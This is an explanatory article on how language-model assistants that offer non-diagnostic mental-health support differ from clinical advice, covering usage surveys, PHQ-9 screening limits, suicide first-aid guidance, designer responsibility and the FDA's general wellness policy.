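# Safety and reliability requirements for language-model assistants that give non-diagnostic mental-health support

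## What are non-diagnostic mental-health assistants, and who uses them?

A non-diagnostic mental-health assistant is a product that lets people talk about stress, low mood, loneliness or similar troubles with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate replies. It gives general information, suggests coping exercises and helps people find care. It does not diagnose people or decide what treatment would suit them. Those are clinical judgements, for which a qualified professional is normally responsible.

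Most people who seek this support from a language model use a general chatbot not designed for it, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. Wellbeing apps such as Wysa and Ash mainly offer emotional support, and their makers often present them as wellness products, which regulators treat more lightly than medical devices. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey paper on US adults, also counts Replika, an app best known for companionship, among the products marketed for mental health. Clinical systems are meant to diagnose or treat. One example is Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot trained on cognitive behavioural techniques, which its developers tested in a randomised trial to see whether it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical models that do not converse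 with users but look for signs of depression in social-media posts or help score symptom questionnaires.

Evidence about one kind of product often does not apply to another. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that earlier reviews mostly cover tools with clinical oversight or safeguards specific to mental health, while much of the reported harm comes from people using general chatbots on their own. A good trial of Therabot therefore provides little evidence about ChatGPT.

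These categories overlap in the market. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a 2024 analysis which found that many of the user-made versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's GPT Store were promoted as emotional support. Users also move between categories. Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, withdrew the app from the United Kingdom in January 2026 because of regulatory uncertainty. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) asked former users where they had gone. General chatbots were the main replacement for 27.1%, and the National Health Service for 4.9%. Only 5.3% of those invited replied, and most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, so the exact shares deserve little weight. General chatbots also predominated in a Belgian survey of 349 users, *Exploring Real-World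 Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026). In its general-public sample, 86.6% used ChatGPT and no respondent named Woebot or Wysa, perhaps because neither works in Dutch.

### From ELIZA to language models

Chatbots have been linked to psychotherapy since 1966, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, a program that imitated a Rogerian therapist, who largely reflects a client's own words back. ELIZA built a question or prompt around a keyword in each message, so when a user mentioned their mother, it invited them to say more about her. Weizenbaum meant it as a testbed for conversation in ordinary language. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) recounts how much it disturbed him when users credited the program with understanding and empathy.

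Most mental-health chatbots before language models followed scripts or decision trees. The user's answer determined the next branch, and the program displayed a sentence that a person had written for that point. Woebot, one of the best-known, used short daily dialogues and mood tracking to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Its software chose the most relevant reply from a fixed set, which made it somewhat more flexible than a plain script. Users of such products commonly complained of repetition.

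A large advantage of the fixed stock was that a clinician could read every sentence before release and remove the bad ones. But the program could still misinterpret a message and send an acceptable sentence at the wrong moment. Scripts were therefore never safe for everybody. Purohit and Heuer mention, for example, 3MR2, a structured system for post-traumatic stress disorder that evaluators considered unsafe for people with a history of suicidality or severe depression to use alone.

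A language model composes each reply piece by piece from the conversation so far. The same message can get different replies on different days, and usually nobody has read a reply before the user does. This flexibility makes replies less repetitive, but it also means there is no finished list of them for a clinician to approve, which was the simplest safety check. Developers can still test a sample of conversations, train the model to give better answers and filter its output.

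### How an assistant is put together

The trained model is only one part of an assistant. A company first trains it on a broad range of text, then usually on example dialogues, and then by reinforcement learning, which scores replies and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. According to Stamatis and colleagues, developers of purpose-built mental-health tools reward clinical appropriateness and health outcomes in addition to, or instead of, engagement and user satisfaction.

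Around the model sit several things that the operator can change without retraining it:

- System instructions are text that the operator places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. They set the role, the tone and the subjects to avoid. The model processes them as text alongside the user's messages, so they steer its replies without guaranteeing them.
- Memory has two forms. Within a conversation the model receives the earlier messages again at each turn, up to a limit. Some products also store notes or a profile and supply them in later sessions.
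- A safety classifier is a separate model that reads messages and flags those needing a different response, for instance the display of a crisis line.
- The interface is what the user sees: the assistant's name and voice, its disclaimers, any age check, and any button that leads to a human being.

Some assistants also look up vetted material, such as a worksheet or a helpline number, and add it to the model's input. Hu and colleagues describe this as a way of grounding replies in established protocols, because the model then relies less on its training for facts. Changing any of these parts can alter what users receive, and two products built on the same model can behave quite differently.

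### Some clinical vocabulary

Five terms from clinical practice recur in the debate over what an assistant may do.

*Diagnosis* is the conclusion that a person's symptoms and history meet the criteria for a named condition in a manual such as the DSM-5 or the ICD-11. *Screening* uses a short standard test to identify people who may have a condition and need a fuller assessment. Common examples are the PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. A high score on either does not establish a diagnosis.

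*Triage* means sorting people by urgency so that those who need immediate help get it first. *Risk assessment* means judging how likely someone is to come to harm or to harm others, and what would make them safer. *Psychoeducation* means teaching people about symptoms, treatments and coping in general terms, for example by explaining how avoiding a feared situation can keep anxiety going. Of the five, psychoeducation fits most easily within non-diagnostic support.

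### How many people use them

Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice in February 2026, and 4% used them for companionship. A George Mason University survey of 507 US adults two months earlier put the share using them for support at 53.6%, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Most other estimates fall between a quarter and a half. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI used it for such support, as did almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

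| People surveyed | What counted as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults, about 1,800 | Mental-health support from a language model | 24% | Cited by Bernaerts and colleagues |
| Adult users of generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other help | Nearly a third | Gawel |
| US adults, about 1,800 | Mental-health support at least once a week | 35% | Cited by Bernaerts and colleagues |
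| Dutch adults with a past or present condition, 771 | Talking about psychological complaints | 38% | Cited by Bernaerts and colleagues |
| US adults with a past or present condition, 499 | Mental-health support from a language model | 49% | Cited by Bernaerts and colleagues |
| US adults, 507 | Managing stress, anxiety or other needs | 53.6% | Open Minds |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. Pew's 10% is a share of all adults, including those who don't use chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew's finding that 49% of Americans now use chatbots, which would make the 10% about one chatbot user in five, not far below the 24% in the table. The George Mason figure is harder to reconcile because it exceeds Pew's estimate of the share of Americans who use chatbots for any purpose.

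Estimates also depend on who is sampled. The 49% estimate comes from people who already identified themselves as having a mental-health condition and whom the researchers recruited online without random selection. Wording affects the results as well, since "managing stress" can include a request for a bedtime routine, which few people would describe as emotional support. One narrative review, cited in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, settled on roughly 27% of users but warned that inconsistent definitions rule out an exact figure. Between a fifth and a third of adult chatbot users seems a reasonable estimate, with a higher share among people in distress.

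Among adults, use for emotional support falls sharply with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives 20% for ages 18 to 29, 13% for ages 30 to 49, and 2% for ages 65 and over. The best figures for adolescents come from two US surveys of people aged 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, fielded in February and March 2025, in which 13.1% had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the figure had risen to 19.2%, or about eight million people, by November 2025.

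That looks like growth of almost half in nine months, but the second questionnaire also listed feeling stressed, which may have raised the count. Among those who had sought advice, the share doing so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Monthly users were therefore a little over 8% of all young people in both surveys, and the increase was among occasional users. In the later survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician.

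Many users already have professional help. Young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely than others to have also asked a chatbot about it (27.7% had). *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of patients on their first visit to a German university hospital's psychotherapy clinic between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered, 30.1% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. These users were 35 years old on average, compared with 44 for the other patients, and women's odds of having used a chatbot this way were about twice men's.

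Therapists often do not know that their patients use chatbots for mental-health support. In the Belgian general-public sample, 64% of the people then in treatment had not told their therapist about the chatbot, though the sample consisted of volunteers who answered open calls, so the percentage may differ elsewhere. Still, Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association in which 77% of 1,200 psychologists had treated patients who used AI for mental-health support.

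### What users value, and where they see limits

Surveys show how many people use these assistants but little about what users get from them. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom, aged 21 to 62, for about an hour each. All reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and were using language models for support at the time, so the study doesn't cover people who had tried an assistant and given it up. The researchers also excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

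Participants most often said they valued the assistants' availability and lack of judgement, with 11 of the 20 mentioning each. One woman in a family conflict faced a wait of four months or more for professional help and turned to ChatGPT because she had nobody else to talk to. One man told ChatGPT things he had kept from his therapist for fear of being judged, and another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Copilot than with a doctor. Participants also liked writing at their own pace and having confused worries organised into steps, and several described the assistant as a friend.

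The researchers are more cautious about some of these benefits. They call the sense of steering the conversation an illusion of control, since a distressed person may steer away from what would help. They also warn that endlessly analyzing anxious thoughts can draw a person further into them.

Participants thought assistants were useful for mild to moderate distress but inadequate for crises, trauma or complicated relationships. One said that a therapist, unlike ChatGPT, can return to a painful subject when the time is right. Participants wanted stronger safeguards and clear routes to human help, but not a ban. Some of their wishes fit poorly with a non-diagnostic role. One man complained that ChatGPT had never given him a questionnaire to see where he fell on a scale and "just goes in kind of blind", which is in effect a request for screening.

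These limits are partly predictions about what people would do in an emergency, and they may act differently when one happens. Of the German outpatients who answered the question, 61.4% had used a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and about two-thirds of those found it unhelpful. One British participant said she would phone her own doctor if she were actively suicidal, but added that someone in that state may lack the insight to accept it.

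## What separates wellbeing support from clinical advice?

Whether a reply counts as support or clinical advice depends on what it does, not on how the product is labelled. An app sold as a wellbeing companion gives a clinical opinion if it tells a user she has panic disorder, and a hospital chatbot can offer support by suggesting a short walk. Zavaleta-Monestel, Herrera-Jiménez and Millán González (2026), in *Mental Health Innovation Is Scaling Faster Than Accountability*, argue that a system's function should count at least as much as its marketing in deciding its maker's duties. They call the boundary between support and intervention porous, because a product sold as a general wellbeing aid can become a user's source of psychological advice.

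### Three tests for a reply

Three questions are enough to place most replies:

- *Conclusion:* does the reply draw a conclusion about this person's condition, including the conclusion that nothing is wrong?
- *Action:* does it direct a clinical action, such as starting, stopping or changing a treatment?
- *Reliance:* does it invite the reliance that people place in a professional?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the reply has moved into clinical judgement. Such a reply is overreach when it comes from an assistant presented as offering only support.

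The conclusion and action tests concern the words of the reply. The reliance test also covers the assistant's name, manner and claims about itself. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) lists the safeguards behind a licensed provider's advice: a code of ethics, specialised training, a duty to report potential harm, usually continuing education, and oversight by a state licensing board. An assistant that sounds like a clinician invites the same trust without having any of these safeguards.

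*Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes a blatant case from Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. One character claimed to have worked in therapy since 1999, hold a counsellor's licence and have training in two kinds of therapy. A small disclaimer at the bottom of the screen told users to treat everything the character said as fiction. Even with this disclaimer, the character failed the reliance test before it gave any advice.

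Telling users that a chatbot is not a therapist may not help them much, even if they believe it. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop said chatbots are not licensed therapists, but many were still unclear about what they should decide for themselves, what a chatbot should help with, and when they needed a human clinician.

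### One question, five replies

Suppose a user writes that they have slept badly for three weeks and stopped seeing friends, and asks whether this is depression. Here are five replies an assistant might send.

| Reply | Conclusion about this person? | Clinical action? | Professional reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting: "Three weeks of bad sleep is wearing, and it sounds lonely too. What has kept you from seeing people?" | No | No | No |
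| General information: "Those can be signs of depression, but stress, grief and physical illness can cause them too. A doctor could help you find out which." | No | No | No |
| Scored questionnaire: "You scored 14 out of 27, which means moderate depression symptoms." | Yes, once the score has a label | No | Often, because the scale is a clinical instrument |
| Named condition: "Yes, this is depression." | Yes | No | Yes |
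| Treatment recommendation: "You need an antidepressant and a course of cognitive behavioural therapy." | Yes, by implication | Yes | Yes |

The reply that only reflects the user's feelings passes every test for being non-clinical, but it can still be inadequate because it leaves the question unanswered. Someone who asks directly about depression and gets only sympathy, week after week, may reasonably infer that there is nothing to worry about.

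General information serves this user better. The reply explains what poor sleep and withdrawal can mean in people generally, leaves open which explanation fits this user, and refers them to someone who can find out. Even a small change in wording, such as "You have two of the main signs," would undo this, because it is a statement about this user that most readers would take as a yes.

Naming the condition fails the conclusion test even if the guess is right. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reference standard for diagnosing major depression in research is a semi-structured interview. A trained diagnostician asks about symptoms, applies clinical judgement and rules out other explanations. The user mentions one recognised symptom, disturbed sleep, and hints at another, loss of interest, but doesn't mention mood,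 physical health, drinking, medication or any recent bereavement. "No, this is just a rough patch" fails for the same reason and could do more harm if it were wrong. Either answer still fails if it opens with "I'm not a doctor, but".

The treatment recommendation fails all three tests. It presupposes a diagnosis, picks the remedy, and does both in the voice of someone entitled to.

### Hard cases

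#### Questionnaires

Users can easily mistake a score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, for a diagnosis because of its items and severity labels. The questionnaire looks neutral because the user supplies all the answers, but its nine items match the nine DSM-5 criteria for a major depressive episode. According to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, people rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 to 3. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms.

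A high score on a depression screening test does not establish that someone has major depression. Köse and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which a cut-off of 10 correctly identified 85% of people with major depression (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 85% of those without it (specificity). If 84 in every 1,000 adults have major depression, in line with one US estimate, about 71 of them would score 10 or more, but so would about 137 of the other 916. Only about a third of the high scorers would have the condition. The share would be about 71% in a group where 300 in 1,000 have it, and an assistant does not know which group its user resembles.

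Those accuracy figures may not apply to the general population either. In the US national survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, 788 of 8,301 people (9.5%) scored 10 or more. At a specificity of 85%, false positives alone should have exceeded that. The test probably produces fewer false positives in the general population than the meta-analysis suggests, but how many fewer is uncertain. Questionnaires also leave out much of what a diagnosis needs. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* lists the person's history, physical illnesses that cause similar symptoms, and how far the symptoms impair daily life.

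An assistant can therefore explain what the PHQ-9 is, or suggest that a user fill one in and take it to a doctor, without drawing a conclusion. An assistant that scores it and tells the user the result is "moderate" has drawn one, though the law may still permit this. According to *Developing policy and regulation for the safer use of artificial intelligence technologies*, a chatbot in Australia that scored the PHQ-9, recommended seeing a doctor at established thresholds and cited the psychiatrists' guidelines would probably not be formally regulated.

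#### Therapy exercises without a diagnosis

Many coping exercises come from therapy, but that doesn't make them treatment. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* evaluates an assistant that offered grounding and perspective-taking exercises under system instructions to avoid diagnosis and prescriptive advice. For a user who sleeps badly, "some people find it helps to get up at the same time each day" is general information with a suggestion, while "your insomnia comes from depression, so follow this programme for six weeks" is a treatment plan.

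Choosing an exercise for a user falls between wellbeing support and clinical advice. An assistant that picks one to suit a particular symptom is doing a little of what a therapist does, and the wellness chatbot was intended for adults who already had mild to moderate anxiety or depressive symptoms. The choice can also be wrong for the user. A psychiatric nurse practitioner whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed, in a study described below, warned that therapy bots might worsen obsessive thinking in someone with undiagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder. An assistant stays closest to support when it offers optional, low-risk exercises and advises the user to stop if they make things worse.

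#### Medication

Suppose the same user adds that they began an antidepressant a month ago and wonders whether it is keeping them awake. An assistant can usefully say that some antidepressants disturb sleep, which is general information found in any patient leaflet, suggest calling the prescriber or a pharmacist, and advise against stopping before that call. Telling the user to take the drug in the morning instead, or to stop for a few days and see, would direct a clinical action. Advising against stopping also steers the user's treatment, but only towards keeping to the existing plan until a professional has looked at it. APA points out that nobody yet knows what people do when a chatbot's advice conflicts with their provider's, which is a further reason not to offer a rival plan.

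#### Asking about suicidal thoughts

Guidelines for the public recommend asking someone whether they are thinking of suicide, even though this sounds like a clinician's job. Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014), in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, used successive rounds of expert rating to decide what a member of the public should do for a suicidal person. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* compared eight such expert panels from different countries and cultures. All eight endorsed 18 actions, including asking whether the person has a plan. A panel endorsed an action if at least 80% of its members (70% in Japan) rated it as essential or important.

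Reviews and meta-analyses cited in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* find no sign that asking people about suicidal thoughts plants the idea, which is a common worry. People often do not mention these thoughts until someone asks.

An assistant can ask about suicide, take the answer seriously and direct the person to help without rating their risk. NICE, England's guideline body, advised in 2022 against using risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment, according to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*. If trained clinicians should not rely on such a scale, an assistant should not tell a user that their risk is low. The eight panels also agreed that not having a plan does not make a person safe.

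### Knowing when to stop

The tests sort written replies well enough, but they are less help in deciding whether a conversation should continue as ordinary support. That decision comes before any reply is written and is itself a judgement about the person.

People without clinical training already have to distinguish wellbeing support from clinical advice. *Psychological first aid* (2011), the World Health Organization's guide for field workers, describes humane and practical help for people who have just been through a crisis. This help is not counselling, and people who aren't professionals can give it. Helpers listen without pressing for details, calm people and connect them with services. The guide tells helpers not to exaggerate their skills and to know their limits. It also lists who needs more advanced help immediately, including people who may hurt themselves or others and people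 too upset to care for themselves or their children.

A short list like this removes some of the judgement from the decision, and an assistant's designers can write one too. But a field worker can see the person's face, ask a colleague and walk the person to a clinic, while an assistant usually has only the text. It still takes judgement to recognise that "I haven't really bothered with food since Sunday" may match an item on the list.

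Borderline cases are hard even for clinicians. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that a chatbot's answer to a health concern often functions as triage, intended or not. They had 50 clinicians sort 112 written cases into four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. On average, two clinicians agreed on a case's level only 63.1% of the time. In 48 cases, the ratings were split between two neighbouring levels.

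Weilnhammer and colleagues then gave the cases to 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mainly in late March 2026. The models did worst on cases that called for an assessment within a week, classifying only 19.6% correctly. Nearly all the errors, across all levels, overstated the urgency.

These conditions made the task easier by giving each chatbot every relevant fact in a single message, typically of more than 500 words, whereas the user who asks about depression has supplied two facts. An assistant would have to ask for the rest, and each further question makes the exchange look more like a clinical interview. Some people also lack insight into their condition. Someone in a manic state may want to discuss a grand business plan, and a chatbot seldom knows the person well enough to recognize the plan as a symptom.

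An assistant could refer everyone to human care as early as possible. At the workshop with young adults, one participant wanted chatbots to act "like a lighthouse" and avoid sustained conversations about mental health. Another objected that some people have no insurance or live with an abusive family, and compared imperfect chatbot support to harm reduction for drug users. The lighthouse approach spares the assistant most of the judgement, but it does not serve people who only wanted to talk or who have no human care available.

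A simple rule would be enough for the user who can't sleep. If the problem has lasted more than two weeks and is disrupting daily life, the assistant should suggest seeing a doctor and continue the conversation. Clinicians can write and check this rule in advance. It would send some people to a doctor unnecessarily, but that is usually less harmful than leaving a depressed person to manage alone. The rule would not determine how urgently someone should see a doctor.

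### Four analogies for what a designer owes

Judging replies one at a time doesn't settle what an assistant's maker should be responsible for overall. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) asked 24 experts in health technology, ethics, policy and clinical care about this for *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, presented at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference.

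The first 18 interviews produced little agreement. One health-policy professor doubted that the public would see this kind of harm the way it sees harm from a bad medicine. But everyone found it useful to compare some of these tools to nutritional supplements and others to over-the-counter drugs. The researchers then read more than 100 US policy documents on supplements, drugs and health services, added two more analogies, and took the results to six new experts, most of them clinicians, and several of the original ones. They did not interview any patients or users.

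The analogies differ in two ways. A tool may come with a guarantee of relief for people with a specific condition, or only with a promise that generally healthy people will feel better. It may also resemble either a product, whose designer must avoid spoiling its contents, or a service, whose quality depends on how the designer delivers it.

| Analogy | Intended users | What the tool offers | What the designer answers for |
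|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritional supplement | Generally healthy people | An ingredient that may help, with little or no guarantee | Honest and complete information; preventing use in place of clinical care, friends or other self-care |
| Yoga instructor | Generally healthy people | A guided practice, with no guaranteed result | The same, though good or bad guidance can change the benefit |
| Over-the-counter drug | People with a specific, non-acute condition | Proven relief, without referral to a specialist | Safety, effectiveness, equal access and honest information |
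| Primary care provider | People with a specific, non-acute condition | Effective treatment, or an effective referral if it fails | Safety, effectiveness, equal access, and the care and referral themselves |

The experts used "ingredient" to mean the proven mechanism through which a tool helps, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. None of them described a tool as responsibly designed if its mechanism could not be identified. Off-the-shelf ChatGPT is such a tool when people use it to de-stress. Several experts compared it with social media, whose makers learned only later that anger and polarisation were keeping users engaged.

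Non-diagnostic assistants belong in the same categories as supplements and yoga instructors. Those two categories differ little, since Cooper and colleagues give both the same priorities and illustrate each with a chatbot that offers cognitive behavioural therapy without guaranteeing its effect. The distinction between promising an effect and guaranteeing one matters much more. If an assistant promises little, whether it works is a lesser concern, and the main danger is that people who need treatment will use it instead.

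That danger applies to the sleep example because the tool is meant for generally healthy people, and a user who asks whether they have depression may not be healthy. By the experts' priorities, the supplement-like assistant must be judged above all on whether this user sees a doctor.

The clinicians among the experts called a proper suicide risk assessment and a guaranteed referral non-negotiable, and said that asking about suicidal thoughts is not enough. One social worker proposed that a tool should react when a user shows extreme behaviour, positive or negative, in three to five interactions in a row, even if they are spread over 24 hours. Taken literally, these demands would require a tool to do one of the most difficult things a clinician does, even though its providers promise almost nothing. A tool that detects warning signs and makes sure that a human assesses the risk would address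 much of the same concern. But someone must be available to take over, and a provider such as a yoga instructor has no on-call psychiatrist.

The experts agreed that risks should be in proportion to benefits but disagreed about what that allows. Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology accepted that a large benefit to many can justify a severe risk to a few, as it does with some drugs. The nurse practitioner cited lamotrigine, a medicine for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Most experts from ethics and human-centred design had strong reservations. One asked whether, after a teenager's suicide, "for most people, it's fine" was the best anyone could do.

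The comparison with lamotrigine is weaker for non-diagnostic assistants than for a proven therapy bot. Lamotrigine treats a grave illness, and the nurse practitioner discusses the danger with each patient beforehand. A non-diagnostic assistant is more like a supplement, with no guarantee of a comparable benefit, and nobody discusses its risks with users before they start.

The experts also disagreed about whether a supplement-like assistant is a responsible design. Some objected to an ineffective tool only if it harmed someone. Others thought limited usefulness was enough to rule it out, and that harm was inevitable where regulation is light and evaluation consists mainly of asking users how they feel. Most held fully informed adults responsible for their own overuse, but one expert doubted that information changes behaviour, since people eat crisps despite the nutrition label. Two participants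 wanted a higher standard than proportionate risk, but neither could say what it should be.

### The dispute over the wellness label

Critics suspect that companies use the "wellness" label mostly to avoid clinical duties. In MedCity News' *Patient-Facing AI*, Ross Harper describes companies that rebrand language-model products as wellness coaches and so excuse themselves from clinical safety requirements. Harper runs Limbic, which makes AI for clinical mental-health services, and would gain from stricter rules for its less clinical rivals. But people without that interest make the same complaint. In *Managing vulnerability*, participants from several sectors objected to a loophole that lets developers escape liability for harm to users by how they frame their products. The APA wants policymakers to close the gap between the stated purpose of "general wellness" products and their actual use.

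One argument against applying clinical standards is that they would make many low-intensity tools unavailable. Cooper and colleagues point to Woebot, which once operated in more than 120 countries and shut down while seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They say it shut down because the FDA had not worked out how to regulate such a system and because competitors built on language models did not seek approval at all. Most earlier companies that sought approval for mental-health software without AI went bankrupt during the process or soon after.

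Losing a tool can also leave its users with less support. After Ash left the United Kingdom, Stamatis and colleagues surveyed its former users. Of those who responded, 26% had since mostly gone without support, and 60.2% said their access to support had become worse. Respondents had used Ash far more than non-respondents, so they were more likely to miss it. Stamatis and colleagues also quote the British government's wish not to "medicalise" normal worries.

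Woebot's failure is a good argument against requiring clinical trials for an app that suggests breathing exercises, but it does not justify letting that app tell people they are depressed. A maker can fairly claim lighter duties if its assistant's replies stay within the three tests, but loses that claim if the assistant interprets symptoms, whatever the product is called. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues propose similar tiers. Makers of low-risk tools would have to give users clear limits, privacy and a way to report problems. Tools that interpret symptoms or give triage-like guidance would also need safety protocols and routes to human care, and tools that diagnose or treat would need independent evidence and regular audits. A maker would have to reassess its tier after any material change to the model, the instructions or the intended users, and complaints could trigger an audit of what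 the tool does in practice.

Even a strict rule about the wellness label would miss most of the use, which happens on general chatbots that make no health claim and carry no such label. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would therefore require any general-purpose system whose makers can foresee its use for mental-health support to recognise a crisis, point to human help and be open about its limits.

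## How does the law draw the line, and what does it require?

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, whether device law applies to a product depends first on what its maker intends it to do, which regulators judge largely by the maker's claims. The makers of two assistants that send identical replies can therefore have different legal duties, even though the functional tests for clinical advice would classify both assistants the same way. US states add their own rules about who may offer therapy, how companies may describe a chatbot, and what must happen when a user mentions suicide.

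### The FDA's wellness policy

Under US law, a product intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease is a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The FDA explains how it currently reads this exclusion in *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document that binds neither the agency nor the public.

A product qualifies under the FDA's general wellness policy if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it presents a low risk to users and other people. The FDA does not intend to check whether such a product is a device or, if it is one, whether it meets the requirements for devices, which include registration, manufacturing standards and safety reporting. Qualifying under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or that it works.

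Wellness claims are of two kinds. Some concern general health and mention no disease, such as claims about relaxation, sleep or self-esteem. Others rely on a generally accepted medical link between a healthy lifestyle and a chronic condition. For the second kind, the FDA requires particular wording: the product "may help to reduce the risk of" a condition or "may help living well with" it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) distinguishes the legal effects of the two kinds.

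| Claim made for low-risk software | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| It helps users relax or manage stress | It is not a device |
| It tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help users live well with anxiety as part of a healthy lifestyle | The FDA does not enforce device requirements |
| It helps treat an anxiety disorder | The wellness policy does not apply |

An app could offer the same breathing exercise under any of these claims. The protection in the second row is weaker than in the first because it depends on an FDA policy that the agency could change without a new law.

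None of the guidance's examples is a chatbot. The closest is software that coaches people with migraine in breathing and relaxation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 update does not specifically address AI products and that questions remain about how the policy applies to generative AI.

#### Suggesting a professional evaluation

A wellness product may tell users that an evaluation by a health professional could be helpful when its outputs fall outside the range suited to wellness use. The FDA attaches four conditions. The notices must not:

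- name a specific disease or condition;
- describe the result as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic;
- include clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations;
- provide ongoing alerts or monitoring meant to manage a disease.

The FDA wrote this rule with wearable sensors in mind, such as those that estimate blood pressure. A conversation has no obvious equivalent of an out-of-range reading, so applying the rule to an assistant is an inference. A cautious maker might still apply it. The assistant could then tell a user who has slept badly for three weeks that a doctor may be able to help, but it could not add the most useful information, that poor sleep and withdrawal can be signs of depression, because that would name a condition.

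The same passage excludes products with prompts that recommend specific clinical action. Read literally, this means an assistant would lose its wellness status if it urged a suicidal user to go to an emergency department. The passage also rules out references to specific diseases. The FDA cannot mean this to apply to every wellness product, because it elsewhere allows claims about living well with anxiety or diabetes. That is a good reason to read the passage as covering only sensors, but the agency has not said so in the guidance.

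#### What counts as low risk

A product is not low risk if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The last criterion is broad enough to cover a harmful conversation, such as one that strengthens a delusion or persuades someone not to seek help. However, the FDA gives examples only of physical dangers, including skin cancer from sunlamps, burns from lasers, electrical stimulation and infection from drawing blood.

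The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a disagreement between makers and critics about whether the existing policy is adequate. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued that the policy already deals with the main dangers of low-risk wellness tools, including generative ones, and opposed detailed new requirements. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health-research group NCHR, considered the distinction between wellness tools and mental-health devices flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection applies more strongly to an assistant than to a sleep tracker, because users choose what to talk about with an assistant, and a company cannot keep them to the subject of stress by marketing the product for it.

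### The advisory committee's hypothetical therapist

The FDA convened that meeting on 6 November 2025 to get outside advice on generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded broadly available AI tools at the start, so the committee's advice concerns products that openly diagnose or treat. The advice gives some idea of what a maker would face if its assistant lost its wellness status.

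The discussion centred on a hypothetical product described in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The product is a language-model device that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and it is intended for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. In the scenario, a clinician prescribes it for home use to a patient with diagnosed major depressive disorder who has become tearful under stress and has consistently refused therapy, but is willing to try software.

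Committee members thought such a device could bring help sooner, particularly in rural and under-resourced areas. They worried about invented or unsafe advice, missed signs of harm, bias, changes in the model over time and overuse. They wanted a clinician, before prescribing the device, to evaluate the patient fully, including for substance use or metabolic problems that can cause psychiatric symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. They also suggested a single-tap button for getting further help.

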